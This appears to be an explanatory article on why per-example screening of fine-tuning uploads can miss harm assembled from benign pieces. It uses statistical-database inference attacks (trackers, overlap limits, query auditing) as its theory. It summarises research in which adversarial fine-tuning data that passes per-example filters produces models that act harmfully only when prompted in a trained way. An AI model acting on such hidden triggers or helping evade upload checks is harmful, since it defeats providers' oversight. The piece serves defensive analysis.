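# Auditing fine-tuning uploads when harm is assembled from individually benign examples

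## How do fine-tuning services check uploads, and what can a check of single examples miss?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model. A developer such as OpenAI first trains a general model on a very large amount of text. A customer with a narrower need then supplies examples of the behaviour it wants. For instance, a hospital might supply discharge letters written in its house style. A second, much shorter round of training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its answers resemble the examples. The customer gets a private version of the model, which usually runs on the provider's computers.

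An upload is the full set of examples that a customer submits for one training job. In supervised fine-tuning, the most common form of the service, each example is a prompt paired with the answer the customer wants. OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning* requires at least ten examples and recommends starting with fifty. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer instead supplies prompts and a grader, a program that scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* allows up to 50,000 examples in one training file.

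Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it can undo the restraint that the developer trained into the model earlier, or add knowledge that the developer would never have put there. Providers therefore check what customers upload. But a provider can read ten thousand examples one at a time, find nothing wrong with any of them, and still not know whether they are harmless together. People who ran statistical databases faced a similar problem from the 1970s onward, because users could combine answers they were allowed to see to work out facts about individuals that they were not allowed to see. The methods for preventing this are called inference control, and they are the nearest thing to a theory of the problem with uploads.

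### Where the providers look

A provider has three chances to catch a bad training job. It can examine the data before training, test the trained model before releasing it to the customer, and watch what the customer does with the model afterwards.

Checking the data is the earliest chance, and providers publish little about how they do it. Reinforcement training files at OpenAI must pass an automated screening, which starts when the customer launches a job and not when the file arrives. Once a file has passed, the customer can use it again without waiting. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers the OpenAI models that Microsoft offers through its Azure cloud, gives more detail. Before training starts, an automatic evaluation looks for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds any of these above a set severity, the job fails,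 the customer receives a message listing the offending categories, and Microsoft does not charge for the run. (The page dates from a time when GPT-4o was among the most advanced models a customer could tune there, so particulars may have changed.)

A customer cannot tell from these descriptions whether the screening judges each example alone or also considers how the examples fit together. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, describe the usual defences as point-wise, meaning they judge one data point at a time. They assembled eight attacks from the research literature, using data whose examples each look harmless to a content filter, and trained all the resulting models through OpenAI's own service. All eight got past the checks then in place, so any screening of the upload as a whole was not enough to stop them.

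Services check again after training. OpenAI tests each tuned model in thirteen categories, including harassment, hate, advice on illicit acts, instructions for self-harm, sexual content involving minors, and sensitive data. Each category has its own pass mark. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks deployment and tells the customer which categories failed. OpenAI's *Safety checks* confirms that the company runs such checks on all fine-tuned models. Microsoft simulates a conversation with the tuned model and blocks deployment if the rate of harmful answers is too high; customers cannot change the thresholds. A newer Microsoft data-privacy page adds that the service logs only whether the model is deployable, which protects the customer's privacy but leaves very little evidence for anyone who later investigates why a bad model passed.

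Testing the trained model audits the whole dataset in one sense, since it measures the combined effect of everything in the upload, but it can miss behavior that its questions don't trigger. When Egler and colleagues put a standard set of harmful questions to their attack models, the models looked fairly safe. Many of them behaved harmfully only when prompted in the specific way their training had set up. A fixed set of questions will tend to miss this. An auditor who reads the upload before choosing the questions does better, though far from perfectly.

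Most of what providers publish about the period after release concerns ordinary misuse and applies to both tuned and untuned models. Microsoft's filters check prompts and answers as they pass through, and a separate system looks for recurring signs of abuse. If it finds them, it may select a sample of the customer's traffic for review, first by AI models and then, if necessary, by Microsoft employees. Customers can apply to be exempted from the human review and the storage that goes with it. OpenAI may restrict or block end users whose activity in biology or chemistry looks risky.

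AWS, Amazon's cloud division, also emphasizes this last stage. Its *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* covers customers' own versions of Amazon's Nova models. Classifiers label harmful content in inputs and outputs, and AWS uses their scores to spot repeated violations. No human sees the traffic, and the service does not store it. If the system finds a likely violation, AWS may ask the customer to explain and may suspend access. On Bedrock, another Amazon service, customers can fine-tune Nova models, several of Meta's Llama models and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, according to AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*. Neither page describes a check of the training data, but that is only weak evidence that Amazon does not make one.

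Thinking Machines Lab, whose Tinker platform is built for people who want to train models themselves, relies mainly on its contract. Its *Service Terms of Use* (2026) make customers responsible for their own datasets and give the company the right "(but not the obligation)" to monitor their use and content, by automated or manual review, so it may review everything or nothing. The same terms let customers download the weights of certain open models, including versions they have modified. Once a customer runs a model on its own machines, the company can no longer monitor the traffic. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) still applies to modified versions of the models it covers, but it relies on customers to comply, so the company has to make any technical checks before the download.

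### OpenAI's withdrawal

OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning, the most studied of these services, is closing. OpenAI restricted access on 7 May 2026, in steps. According to the blog of Tessl, a software company, new organisations lost the ability to create training jobs first, followed by customers who had not run a tuned model in the previous 60 days. Everyone else loses it in January 2027, and OpenAI's email to customers, quoted by one of them in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, gives the last day as 6 January. Tessl reports that OpenAI told developers its newer models reduce the need for fine-tuning.

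Models that customers have already tuned keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, which will be soon for most of them. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that OpenAI will remove GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions from its API on 14 January 2027, along with the models tuned from them. A customer who tunes GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day will have about a week to use the result.

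Other companies still offer fine-tuning, including of OpenAI's models. In a February schedule, Microsoft (2026) planned to offer training on the GPT-4.1 family until it retires the base models, and to keep tuned versions running for a year after that. The closure of OpenAI's own service does affect the evidence, because all thirteen models that Egler and colleagues audited, including the harmless ones, were fine-tuned there. Their results therefore describe checks that will soon go out of use. Other providers' checks may be better or worse.

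### The limit of a per-example filter

One limit holds for every provider, because it follows from the form of the check. Let *f* be any rule that looks at a single training example and either accepts or rejects it. The per-example filter *F* built on *f* judges a dataset *D* like this:

*F* accepts *D* if and only if *f* accepts every *x* in *D*.

Now take four examples, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. Suppose the datasets {*a*, *c*} and {*b*, *d*} are harmless, and the provider insists on accepting them, since turning away harmless customers is bad for business. Suppose also that {*a*, *b*} is harmful. Then:

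1. *F* accepts {*a*, *c*}, so *f* accepts *a*.
2. *F* accepts {*b*, *d*}, so *f* accepts *b*.
3. *f* accepts both *a* and *b*, so *F* accepts {*a*, *b*}.

The proof holds however good the rule *f* is, as long as its verdict on *a* doesn't depend on what else is in the upload. The rule could be a list of forbidden words, a large language model, or a panel of chemists who spend a week on each example.

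Conversely, a per-example filter that stops {*a*, *b*} has to reject *a* or *b*, so it also rejects {*a*, *c*} or {*b*, *d*}. The provider therefore either misses an attack or raises a false alarm. Refining *f* can change which error occurs, but it can't rule out both at once.

A per-example filter *F* rejects an upload if its check *f* rejects any example in it. Such a filter can classify every upload correctly if and only if each harmful upload contains at least one example that makes any upload containing it harmful. To show that this condition is necessary, suppose *F* is always right. For each harmful upload, *f* must reject some example *x* in it. *F* then rejects every upload containing *x*, so all of those uploads are harmful. To show that it is sufficient, let *f* reject exactly the examples that make any upload containing them harmful. *F* then rejects every harmful upload, because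 each contains such an example, and accepts every harmless upload, because none does.

Working instructions for a weapon come close to meeting this condition, since hardly any surrounding material would make them acceptable. Filtering single examples is therefore sensible, and a provider shouldn't stop doing it because of the proof. But the filter fails on examples whose harm depends on what else is in the upload.

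### A code taught one digit at a time

Suppose a provider has promised not to let anyone train a model to reveal a museum's vault code, 7391. An upload contains four relevant examples, each of which gives one digit of the code and its position.

An outsider who has seen none of the examples faces 10,000 possible codes. Any one example cuts this to 1,000, which is still too many to try by hand. A harmless upload could include one of them, such as a remark that the code begins with 7, among a few dozen answers about the museum's opening hours and history. Suppose the provider accepts four uploads like this, each revealing a different digit of the code. By the argument above, extended from two examples to four, its per-example filter must also accept the upload that contains all four digits and so reveals the whole code.

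An upload that reveals two digits leaves 100 possible codes, while one that reveals three leaves only ten, which a burglar could try in minutes. A reasonable policy might therefore permit two digits in an upload and forbid three. Someone who examines the whole upload can apply that policy by counting the digits. A per-example filter can't, because it must either always allow a given digit or always block it.

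A provider can choose never to accept the pieces, and for the vault code that is plainly the right choice. Almost no honest customer needs to teach a model any digit of a vault code, so the provider could refuse every such example and lose almost nothing. The proof becomes a practical problem when honest customers do need the pieces, such as ordinary facts of chemistry or routine fragments of computer code. How much a strict filter would burden those customers depends on how often the same pieces appear in legitimate uploads, which will vary by subject.

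The vault example also shows why a general test of the trained model may not help. Two of OpenAI's thirteen categories cover sensitive data, so a test answer that leaked the code might well count as a failure. But the code would appear only if somebody asked about the vault, and a tester who hasn't read the upload has no reason to ask about it.

### How far the proof reaches

The proof needs only one set of four examples with the right properties. It doesn't show how many such sets exist or how often customers submit one. The attacks that Egler and colleagues collected show that researchers can produce harmful uploads from examples that pass when checked one by one. But the attacks were chosen because they were hard to detect, and the collection doesn't show what share of real uploads resemble them. If that share is tiny, as it could be, nearly all the customers checked by even a good audit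 of whole datasets would be innocent, and the audit's false positive rate would matter a great deal.

The proof also doesn't show that training on such a dataset works. It treats "harmful" as a label that somebody has attached to {*a*, *b*}, but in a real service an upload is harmful only if it changes how the trained model behaves. To give away the vault code, the model would have to retain four facts from four separate examples and combine them in the right order when a user asks, which it might fail to do. OpenAI's guide warns that the number of examples needed varies greatly, and it includes advice for customers who see no effect from fifty good ones. The same upload could teach the code to one base model and leave another unchanged, so whether it is harmful depends on the model as well as the data. Researchers have run several experiments to test whether harmless-looking data does change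 models in harmful ways.

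## How can permitted database answers be combined to reveal a secret?

In an attack on a statistical database, the user combines the answers rather than relying on a model to do it, and subtraction is often enough.

A statistical database answers questions about groups of people, such as their number or total earnings, but withholds facts about individuals. A census is the classic example. *Security-Control Methods for Statistical Databases* (Adam and Wortmann, 1989) gives the example of a hospital where doctors can read a patient's whole record, while researchers using the same database get only counts and averages.

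A total for too small a group can reveal a secret, since the "total" salary of one person is that person's salary. Adam and Wortmann quote an account in which the US Census Bureau gave the American Medical Association statistics on 188 Illinois doctors in 1963, divided so finely by category, specialty and area that readers could identify individuals. Designers therefore set a minimum group size. They also needed a maximum, because a user who can get the total for everybody and the total for everybody except one person can subtract to find that person's salary.

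Under a simple size rule with threshold *k*, a database of *N* records answers a query only if the group has at least *k* members and at most *N* − *k*. Like a per-example filter, this rule fails because it judges each request alone.

### Subtracting one permitted sum from another

Suppose a theatre with ten employees has a database that gives counts and salary totals for any group a user can describe by department, contract and parking permit. Users cannot search by name.

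| Name | Department | Contract | Parking permit | Salary (thousands of euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | Lighting | Full-time | Yes | 34 |
| Bea | Lighting | Full-time | No | 38 |
| Carlos | Lighting | Full-time | Yes | 31 |
| Dina | Lighting | Part-time | No | 22 |
| Emil | Wardrobe | Full-time | No | 29 |
| Farah | Wardrobe | Part-time | Yes | 18 |
| Goran | Wardrobe | Part-time | No | 16 |
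| Hana | Office | Full-time | Yes | 45 |
| Ivo | Office | Full-time | Yes | 40 |
| Jun | Office | Part-time | No | 21 |

The theatre sets *k* = 2, so the database answers questions about groups of two to eight people. A user who knows that Dina works part-time in lighting wants to know her salary. The database refuses to total the salaries of part-time lighting staff, because that group has one member. It also refuses to total everyone else's, because that group has nine. But it will answer these two queries:

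- total salary of lighting staff (four people): 125
- total salary of full-time lighting staff (three people): 103

The difference is 22, which is Dina's salary. The matching counts, four and three, confirm that only one person fits the description.

The second group is what researchers call an individual tracker, because it lets the user track down one person. Suppose a description *C* that fits only the target can be split into two parts, *A* and *B*. Here *A* is "works in lighting" and *B* is "works part-time". The tracker *T* is everyone who fits *A* but not *B*. Writing *q* for any count or sum, the forbidden answer is

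*q*(*C*) = *q*(*A*) − *q*(*T*),

and the attack works whenever *A* and *T* are both of a permitted size.

Jan Schlörer of the University of Ulm described this attack in 1975 for databases that give only counts, which a user can use to test guesses. Suppose the theatre's database published no totals but let users describe groups by salary. A user could ask how many lighting staff either work full-time or earn under 25,000 euros. The answer is four, one more than the number of full-timers, so Dina earns under 25,000. A few more guesses would narrow down her salary further.

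The user has to know enough about Dina to single her out. Someone who knows only that she works in lighting and has no parking permit can't tell her apart from Bea, and learns only that the two of them earn 60 together. But Bea could work out Dina's salary by subtracting her own from 60.

### One tracker for the whole database

An individual tracker has to be built afresh for each target. Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979), in *The Tracker*, showed that a single group can do the job for every forbidden query in a database. They called it a general tracker. Let *C* be a group too small to ask about and *T* a group of moderate size. For counts,

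*q*(*C*) = *q*(*C* or *T*) + *q*(*C* or not *T*) − *N*.

Everyone outside *C* is either in *T* or not, so the two queries together count each of those people once. They count each member of *C* twice. Subtracting *N*, the total number of people, leaves only the members of *C*, each counted once.

At the theatre, let *T* be the five people with parking permits. Six people either work part-time in lighting or have a permit. Five people either work part-time in lighting or have no permit, because Dina is already among the five without one. Adding these two counts and subtracting the total of ten people gives the forbidden count, 6 + 5 − 10 = 1.

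For salaries, the theatre's total payroll replaces *N*. The size rule blocks a direct question about all ten people, but the permit holders earn 168 together and the others earn 126, so the total payroll is 294. The two padded groups earn 190 and 126, so Dina's salary is 190 + 126 − 294 = 22, as before. This time the tracker is unrelated to lighting or part-time work.

The condition on the size of *T* is

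2*k* ≤ size of *T* ≤ *N* − 2*k*.

If *C* has fewer than *k* members and *T* has at most *N* − 2*k*, then *C* and *T* together have fewer than *N* − *k*, so the database will answer. The group "not *T*" must also have at most *N* − 2*k* members, so *T* must have at least 2*k*. With ten records and *k* = 2, a general tracker has four, five or six members. If the forbidden group is too large rather than too small, the user applies the formula to everybody outside it and subtracts the result from the total. The user never needs more than six queries.

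Suitable groups are not rare. Denning and colleagues proved that a general tracker must exist if *N* is at least 4*k* and the records fall into at least 2*k* + 1 distinguishable classes. The theatre needs five classes and has eight. They also cite Schlörer's finding that when the values of each attribute are equally common, often more than 99 percent of the possible groups are general trackers, so a user can find one by guessing. Real data are less evenly distributed, but in an experiment on a medical database, reported in Dorothy Denning's textbook *Cryptography and Data Security* (1982), a search procedure often found a tracker within one or two queries. Greater variety among the people in a database makes it more useful to researchers but also more likely to contain a tracker.

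### Raising the threshold

A general tracker can exist only if *k* is at most a quarter of *N*, so the theatre could rule one out by raising *k* to 3. The database would then answer only about groups of three to seven. But lighting has four members, three of them full-time, so the original subtraction of 103 from 125 would still work.

At *k* = 4 the database refuses to answer about the three full-timers. The user can then add the two part-time wardrobe staff to both groups. The enlarged groups have six and five members, with totals of 159 and 137, so the difference is still 22. Schlörer called this kind of padding a mask.

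At *k* = 5 the database answers only about groups of exactly five, and no user can subtract a smaller group from a larger one. Now suppose that Jun is the curious user. Jun asks for two totals:

- all lighting staff and full-time wardrobe staff: 154
- full-time lighting staff, full-time wardrobe staff and part-time office staff: 153

The groups are identical except that the first contains Dina and the second contains Jun. Dina therefore earns one thousand more than Jun, and Jun knows his own salary is 21.

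The theatre's database now answers questions only about groups of half the staff, but this still doesn't protect Dina. Denning and colleagues described a general method, the double tracker, which uses a pair of groups and can work for *k* up to a third of *N*. Schlörer later found a method that can work for *k* close to half of *N*. In a textbook, Denning calls controls that restrict only group size "doomed to failure".

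### Limiting the overlap between queries

The successful subtractions all compare nearly identical groups. Jun's two groups, for example, share four of their five members. The database could try refusing any query whose group shares more than *r* records with the group in an earlier query, instead of checking each query on its own.

Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, worked out how much protection such a limit can give. In their model every query asks for the sum of exactly *m* values, any two queries share at most *r* records, and the user knows *p* of the values in advance. To learn one new value, the user then needs at least

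1 + (*m* − (*p* + 1)) / *r*

queries.

The proof counts the values that must cancel. To find one person's value, a user adds and subtracts answers until every other unknown value cancels. The first query contains *m* values, of which at most *p* + 1 can remain: the *p* values the user already knows and the one being sought. The other *m* − (*p* + 1) must cancel, so each has to appear in at least one more query. The overlap limit allows each later query to contain at most *r* of them, so the user needs at least (*m* − (*p* + 1))/*r* further queries.

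In Jun's attack, *m* = 5, *r* = 4 and *p* = 1, so the formula gives a lower bound of 1¾ queries. Jun therefore needed at least two queries, and used two.

A stricter limit raises the minimum number of queries but doesn't stop the attack. Suppose the theatre requires groups of exactly three, allows any two groups to share at most one person, and lets users list people by name. A user with no prior knowledge then needs at least three queries, and an attack from Denning's textbook takes five. The user arranges six of Dina's colleagues in two rows of three and asks for the total of each row, then for the total of each column with Dina added.

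| | First column | Second column | Third column | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First row | Amir, 34 | Bea, 38 | Carlos, 31 | 103 |
| Second row | Emil, 29 | Farah, 18 | Goran, 16 | 63 |
| Column total with Dina | 85 | 78 | 69 | |

The column answers add up to 232, which includes each colleague once and Dina three times. The row answers add up to 166, which includes each colleague once. The difference, 66, is three times Dina's value, so her value is 22. No two of these groups share more than one person.

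Dobkin and colleagues showed that the same pattern works for any *m*. When queries may share only one record, it takes 2*m* − 1 queries and a database of at least *m*² − *m* + 1 records. For groups of 100, a user with no prior knowledge needs between 100 and 199 queries, and 9,901 records are enough. If queries may share ten records, the lower bound drops from 100 queries to eleven. A computer program could run 199 queries quickly. Adam and Wortmann judge that the bound is no practical hindrance for typical group sizes and overlaps.

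The grid requires the user to choose exactly who is in each group, but most statistical databases accept only descriptions. Amir and Carlos have the same department, contract and permit status, so no description in the theatre's system can select one without the other. Denning's textbook accepts that a database might in practice be safe from such attacks, especially when the user has no computer to help compose the queries. Restricting users to descriptions does not stop trackers, however, because they are built from descriptions.

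Dobkin and colleagues thought the attacks were obscure enough that it would be hard to tell whether a series of simple queries gives something away. But they also drew a defence from their bound, which is to limit the overlap between queries and cut each user off before the number of queries reaches the bound. Within the model, this defence is guaranteed to work, unlike the size rule. However, the guarantee depends on *p*, the number of values the user already knows, which the operator can only guess. A user who knows all but one of the values in a group needs only a single query to find the last one.

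### Why the limits cost too much

A database with a tight limit on overlap is of little use to its intended users, because most studies compare a group with part of itself. The theatre's manager may have good reasons to want the total pay of all lighting staff and that of the full-timers among them, but those two queries together expose Dina's pay. Denning and Schlörer (1983), in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, point out that once the system has released a total for the whole database, it would have to withhold most other statistics. They conclude that overlap control "has no practical interest".

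It also takes a lot of memory and computation, because the system has to store every query and compare each new group with all the old ones. Denning, in *Secure Statistical Databases with Random Sample Queries* (1980), knew of no efficient way to do this. If the theatre keeps a separate history for each user, Jun can get around the check by asking for one total and having a friend ask for the other. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Inference Control* adds that one person may register under two names, and that somebody may later take over an honest user's account. A single history for all users would prevent this, but each user would then be refused some answers because of what strangers had asked.

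Denning's 1980 paper traces all the attacks to users' control over which records go into each group. A year earlier, Denning, Denning and Schwartz had concluded that a database cannot both give exact statistics for arbitrary groups and keep individual records completely secret, so its operator has to give up some of one or the other. Later researchers tried to work out what a user's whole history of queries reveals, or added random noise to the answers.

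Companies still use both of the old rules. AWS Clean Rooms, which lets companies analyse each other's data without seeing the underlying records, has a minimum group size that customers can set for individual columns at anything from 2 to 100,000 people. AWS's *Considerations and limitations* explains how to defeat it. In its example, one query returns a sales department's total earnings, 1,000,000, and another returns the total without Jane, 950,000. Both queries pass the size check, and subtracting one result from the other shows that Jane earns 50,000. AWS says that a threshold applied to each query doesn't address this, and it recommends adding noise and limiting access to the data.

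Google uses a check similar to overlap control in Ads Data Hub, its service for analysing advertising data. According to Google's *Difference checks*, the system is likely to drop a set of results that closely resembles a recent one. Google advises customers to change the dates or campaigns in their queries so that the results overlap less. An honest analyst who wanted the original comparison has to settle for a different one, a drawback that Denning and Schlörer described in 1983.

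### When the collection itself is the secret

*Inference and Aggregation Issues In Secure Database Management Systems* (Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues, 1996), a report for the US National Computer Security Center, describes two related problems. The inference problem is how to stop authorised users from deducing information they are not authorised to have. Each attack on Dina's salary is an example, since it is a way to deduce a figure that was confidential before anyone asked a question. The aggregation problem arises when an organisation classifies a collection more highly than the items in it. Governments, for example, treat some collections as secret even though no single item in them is.

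The traditional example of aggregation is an intelligence agency's telephone book, which is classified even though each entry is unclassified. It is hard to say what the book reveals. It might be the agency's size, the strength of a particular department, or the identity of employees with special skills. Ashby and colleagues argue that somebody has to settle this before writing a rule, because the right rule depends on the answer.

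In their example of an army troop list, information about each unit is unclassified and the full list is classified, but it is hard to get anyone to say how many units a list can contain before it becomes secret. If the secret is the army's fighting strength, a list of combat units reveals it directly. A list of communications units might also reveal it, since a reader could estimate the size of the force they support. A limit on the number of entries would treat both lists the same as an equally long list of only civilian offices.

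Fault reports from a communications network are a clearer example. Knowing that one or two circuits are down doesn't help an attacker much, but a full list of failed circuits may show that the whole network depends on a single remaining link. The operators can't keep each report secret and still get repairs done, so they protect the full set. The aggregation rule here is a rough guard against an inference, and Ashby and colleagues say that most rules based on the size of a collection have this purpose. In 1996 nobody had an effective mechanism for enforcing such rules, and some researchers thought the rules themselves were unsound.

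Some aggregation rules protect a pairing of facts rather than a quantity of them. An employee's name and the figure 22,000 may each be public, while the fact that this employee earns that amount is confidential. Anyone who sees the two together learns the secret without having to deduce anything. Ashby and colleagues consider this the easier kind to control, because a database designer can label the link between name and salary as sensitive and restrict access to it.

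The difference matters when writing a check, because an inference problem has a definite test, at least in principle. The checker works out how many values of Dina's salary are still possible given everything the user has seen. This requires knowing what the user has seen, including outside the database. Ashby and colleagues note that many researchers consider only information inside the database, while real adversaries also use common knowledge and whatever they know about the subject. For example, Jun's most useful fact, his own salary, came from his payslip rather than the database.

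An aggregation problem has no such test until somebody names the fact that the collection would reveal. The museum can name its secret, the vault code, and count the codes that remain possible. The intelligence agency can count the pages of its telephone book, but it can't determine from that count alone how many pages are safe to release.

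## How does a database auditor judge a whole history of queries?

Query auditing was the first method to judge the whole set of queries. A size rule checks only one query, and an overlap rule compares only two. An auditor is a program that sits between the user and the database and keeps a log of every query it has answered. When a new query arrives, the auditor checks whether the new answer, combined with everything in the log, would determine any one person's value. If so, it refuses to answer.

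Three people are enough to show why comparing queries two at a time falls short. Suppose a user asks the theatre for the total pay, in thousands of euros, of each pair among Amir, Bea and Carlos:

- Amir and Bea: 72
- Bea and Carlos: 69
- Amir and Carlos: 65

Each query covers two people, and any two queries share one person. No two of the answers are enough to determine any of the three salaries, but all three together are. The first and third answers add up to 137, which counts Amir's salary twice and the others once. Subtracting the second answer, 69, leaves 68, so Amir earns 34, Bea 38 and Carlos 31. This is the smallest case of the grid attack that exposed Dina.

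A rule that accepts every harmless pair of queries has to accept all three of these, much as a per-example filter has to accept a harmful combination of harmless examples. Checking queries three at a time would catch this case but miss larger ones. Suppose five people sit in a ring and each query returns the total pay of two neighbours. No salary can be worked out from any four of the five totals, but all five together reveal every salary. The same is true of larger rings with an odd number of people, so checking any fixed number of queries at a time can miss a disclosure.

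### Queries as rows of ones and zeros

In the earliest proposals for auditing, a person read the query log by hand. *Auditing and Inference Control in Statistical Databases* (Chin and Ozsoyoglu, 1982) replaced that person with Audit Expert, an algorithm that audits sum queries. It stores each answered query as a row with one column per person, with a 1 for each person whose value is in the sum and a 0 for everyone else.

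| Query | Amir | Bea | Carlos | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 0 | 72 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 1 | 69 |
| Third | 1 | 0 | 1 | 65 |

A user can multiply answers by any number, add them and subtract them. Doing the same to the rows shows whose salaries the result contains. The row space is the set of all rows a user can build this way. If it contains Amir's unit vector (1, 0, 0), which has a 1 in his column and 0s elsewhere, the same steps applied to the answers give his salary. The auditor therefore refuses a new query if adding its row would bring anybody's unit vector into the row space.

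With the first two queries in the log, every row the user can build has the form (*s*, *s* + *t*, *t*). A unit vector needs two zeros, and if any two of these three entries are zero, so is the third. The auditor can answer both queries. The third query changes this, because

½ × [(1, 1, 0) + (1, 0, 1) − (0, 1, 1)] = (1, 0, 0),

so the auditor refuses it.

If salaries can be any numbers, this test makes no mistakes in either direction. When a person's unit vector is not in the row space, we can always change that person's salary and adjust others so that every answer stays the same. After the first two answers, for example, Amir and Carlos could each earn a thousand more and Bea a thousand less. The totals would still be 72 and 69, so the user can't determine any of the three salaries.

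The auditor keeps the rows in a simplified form, using the elimination method that students learn for solving simultaneous equations, so it doesn't have to search through combinations. An exposed person then appears as a row with only one non-zero entry. If a new query is a combination of old ones, the user could already have calculated the answer, so the auditor gives it and stores nothing. A database of *L* people never needs more than *L* rows, however long the history. Adam and Wortmann wrote that each new query takes at most on the order of *L*² steps. That is about a hundred steps for the theatre but about a trillion for a million people, and they considered the method suitable only for small databases.

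Auditing permits many comparisons that a tight overlap limit would block. The theatre's manager can have the totals for all full-time staff (217) and for full-time office staff (85), because the difference covers four people. The two lighting totals together expose Dina, so the auditor gives whichever one the manager asks for first and refuses the other.

Answering queries first come, first served may be a poor policy, because an early query of little interest can block several useful ones. Chin and Ozsoyoglu showed that choosing which queries to answer to release the most information without exposing anybody is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves the problem in time that grows only as a fixed power of the input size.

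The auditor also runs out of new answers to give. With ten employees, it can release at most nine independent salary totals, because a tenth would reveal every salary. After that, users can get only what they could already calculate. A large database allows many more new answers. As an encouraging first result, *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing* (Nabar, Marthi and colleagues, 2006) shows that the auditor of such a database need not refuse queries often if it guards only against users working out an exact value from sums.

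### Auditing before and after the answers go out

An offline auditor examines a complete list of queries and their answers to determine whether they have already revealed confidential information, so it can detect a breach but not prevent it. An online auditor decides whether to answer each query as it arrives, without knowing what the user will ask next.

Offline auditing suits an investigation. *Auditing SQL Queries* (Motwani, Nabar and Thomas, 2008) describes how to judge whether a batch of past queries in SQL, the standard database language, is suspicious, given a part of the database that should have stayed confidential. The paper offers several definitions of "suspicious", which differ in how reliably they detect a disclosure and how hard they are to check.

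For sums of arbitrary numbers, the row-space test works for both offline and online auditing. An offline auditor enters all the rows and looks for a unit vector, while an online auditor adds one row at a time and repeats the test before each answer goes out. For several other kinds of query, running an offline test before each answer is unsafe.

### How the cost depends on the kind of query

Sums over a range take less time to audit than sums over arbitrary groups. If the employees are listed in a fixed order, such as by age, and every query covers consecutive employees, the time per query falls from the order of *L*² to the order of *L*, at least until the number of queries reaches *L*. Adam and Wortmann credit this improvement to a 1984 paper by Chin and others.

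Maximum queries, which return the highest value in a group, also have a simple test. Suppose the highest salary among Amir and Bea is 38, and the highest among Amir and Carlos is 34. The second answer puts a ceiling of 34 on Amir, so the 38 must be Bea's. The 34 could belong to either Amir or Carlos. In general, each person's ceiling is the lowest answer to any query that includes them. A user learns someone's exact value if and only if that person is the only one in some answered query whose ceiling is as high as the answer. In the lecture slides *Query Auditing*, Shmatikov attributes this rule to Jon Kleinberg, Christos Papadimitriou and Prabhakar Raghavan.

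Yes-or-no data are much harder. Suppose the theatre records whether each employee belongs to a union, as 1 for yes and 0 for no, and answers three queries:

- members among Amir, Bea and Dina: 1
- members among Bea and Carlos: 1
- members among Amir and Carlos: 1

The row-space test detects no disclosure because it assumes the values could be any numbers. In that case, Amir's and Bea's could both rise a little while Carlos's fell by the same amount and Dina's by twice as much, and no answer would change. But each value must be 0 or 1, since a person either is a union member or isn't. The last two counts show that Amir and Bea have the same status. If both were members, the first count would be at least 2, so neither is. Carlos and Dina must then be members, and the user knows all four statuses. The example is adapted from Shmatikov's slides, which use letters instead of the theatre's staff.

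In 2003 Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan proved that auditing counts of yes-or-no data is coNP-complete. An auditor that handled every case in polynomial time would therefore give a polynomial-time method for every NP-complete problem. *Computational Complexity of Auditing Finite Attributes in Statistical Databases* (Jonsson and Krokhin, 2008) gives a short proof based on the NP-complete problem of deciding, for a list of groups of three people, whether some of the people can be chosen so that each group contains exactly one chosen person.

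A slight variant of their proof uses only answers that a real database could give. It adds a new person, Kim, to every group in the puzzle, and the database answers that each enlarged group contains exactly one union member. These answers are all true if Kim is the only member. If Kim is not a member, exactly one person in each original group must be, and those people solve the puzzle. The user can therefore be sure that Kim is a member exactly when the puzzle has no solution. An auditor that could always tell whether the user can be sure could also tell which puzzles have solutions.

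This is a worst-case result, which means nobody can promise a fast decision on every history of queries. But if the database covers only ten employees, an auditor can try all 1,024 combinations of yes and no, and real histories may be far easier to decide than the puzzles in the proof.

Jonsson and Krokhin extended the analysis to any attribute with a limited number of values and to any kind of statistical query. They identified all the kinds that an auditor can handle in polynomial time. The rest are coNP-complete if a conjecture about a related class of problems holds, and Andrei Bulatov and Dmitriy Zhuk each proved that conjecture in 2017. Jonsson and Krokhin also studied auditors that guard against near-disclosure, where the answers narrow a value to *K* possibilities or fewer. The museum's rule about its vault code was of this type, since the rule depended on how many codes remained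 possible. For attributes with at least three values, they found kinds of query for which an auditor can quickly detect a fully revealed value but has no known fast way to detect a value narrowed to two possibilities.

The same difficulty arises with salaries. The row-space test lets a user learn that Farah and Goran, the two part-time wardrobe staff, earn 34 together. If everybody knows that the theatre pays nobody less than 16, each of them must earn between 16 and 18. The user now knows both salaries closely, even though no unit vector has entered the row space. Auditors can protect intervals as well as exact values. However, *An Efficient Online Auditing Approach to Limit Private Data Disclosure* describes the existing methods as requiring a lot of time and memory for arbitrary queries, and recasts the problem as a linear program to reduce these demands.

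An auditor can also save effort by accepting some unnecessary refusals. Shmatikov's slides give a quick sufficient test for yes-or-no data, again from Kleinberg and his co-authors. Suppose each employee has a counterpart with the opposite union status who appears in exactly the same queries. Swapping their statuses would change no count, so the answers can't reveal either one. An auditor that answers only when every employee has such a counterpart never releases a revealing set of counts, though it refuses some harmless queries. However, it has to use the employees' real union statuses to apply the test.

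### How a refusal can reveal the secret

The row-space auditor uses only group membership, not salaries, to decide whether to refuse a query, so the user could have predicted every refusal and learns nothing from one. Auditors for maximum queries and for yes-or-no data do use the answers, including the one they are deciding whether to withhold.

Suppose three people have the secret values *a*, *b* and *c*. A user asks for the highest of the three, and the auditor replies that max(*a*, *b*, *c*) = 9. The user then asks for max(*a*, *b*). There are two possibilities:

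1. If max(*a*, *b*) is 9, the answer is harmless. The 9 could be either *a* or *b*, and *c* could be anything up to 9.
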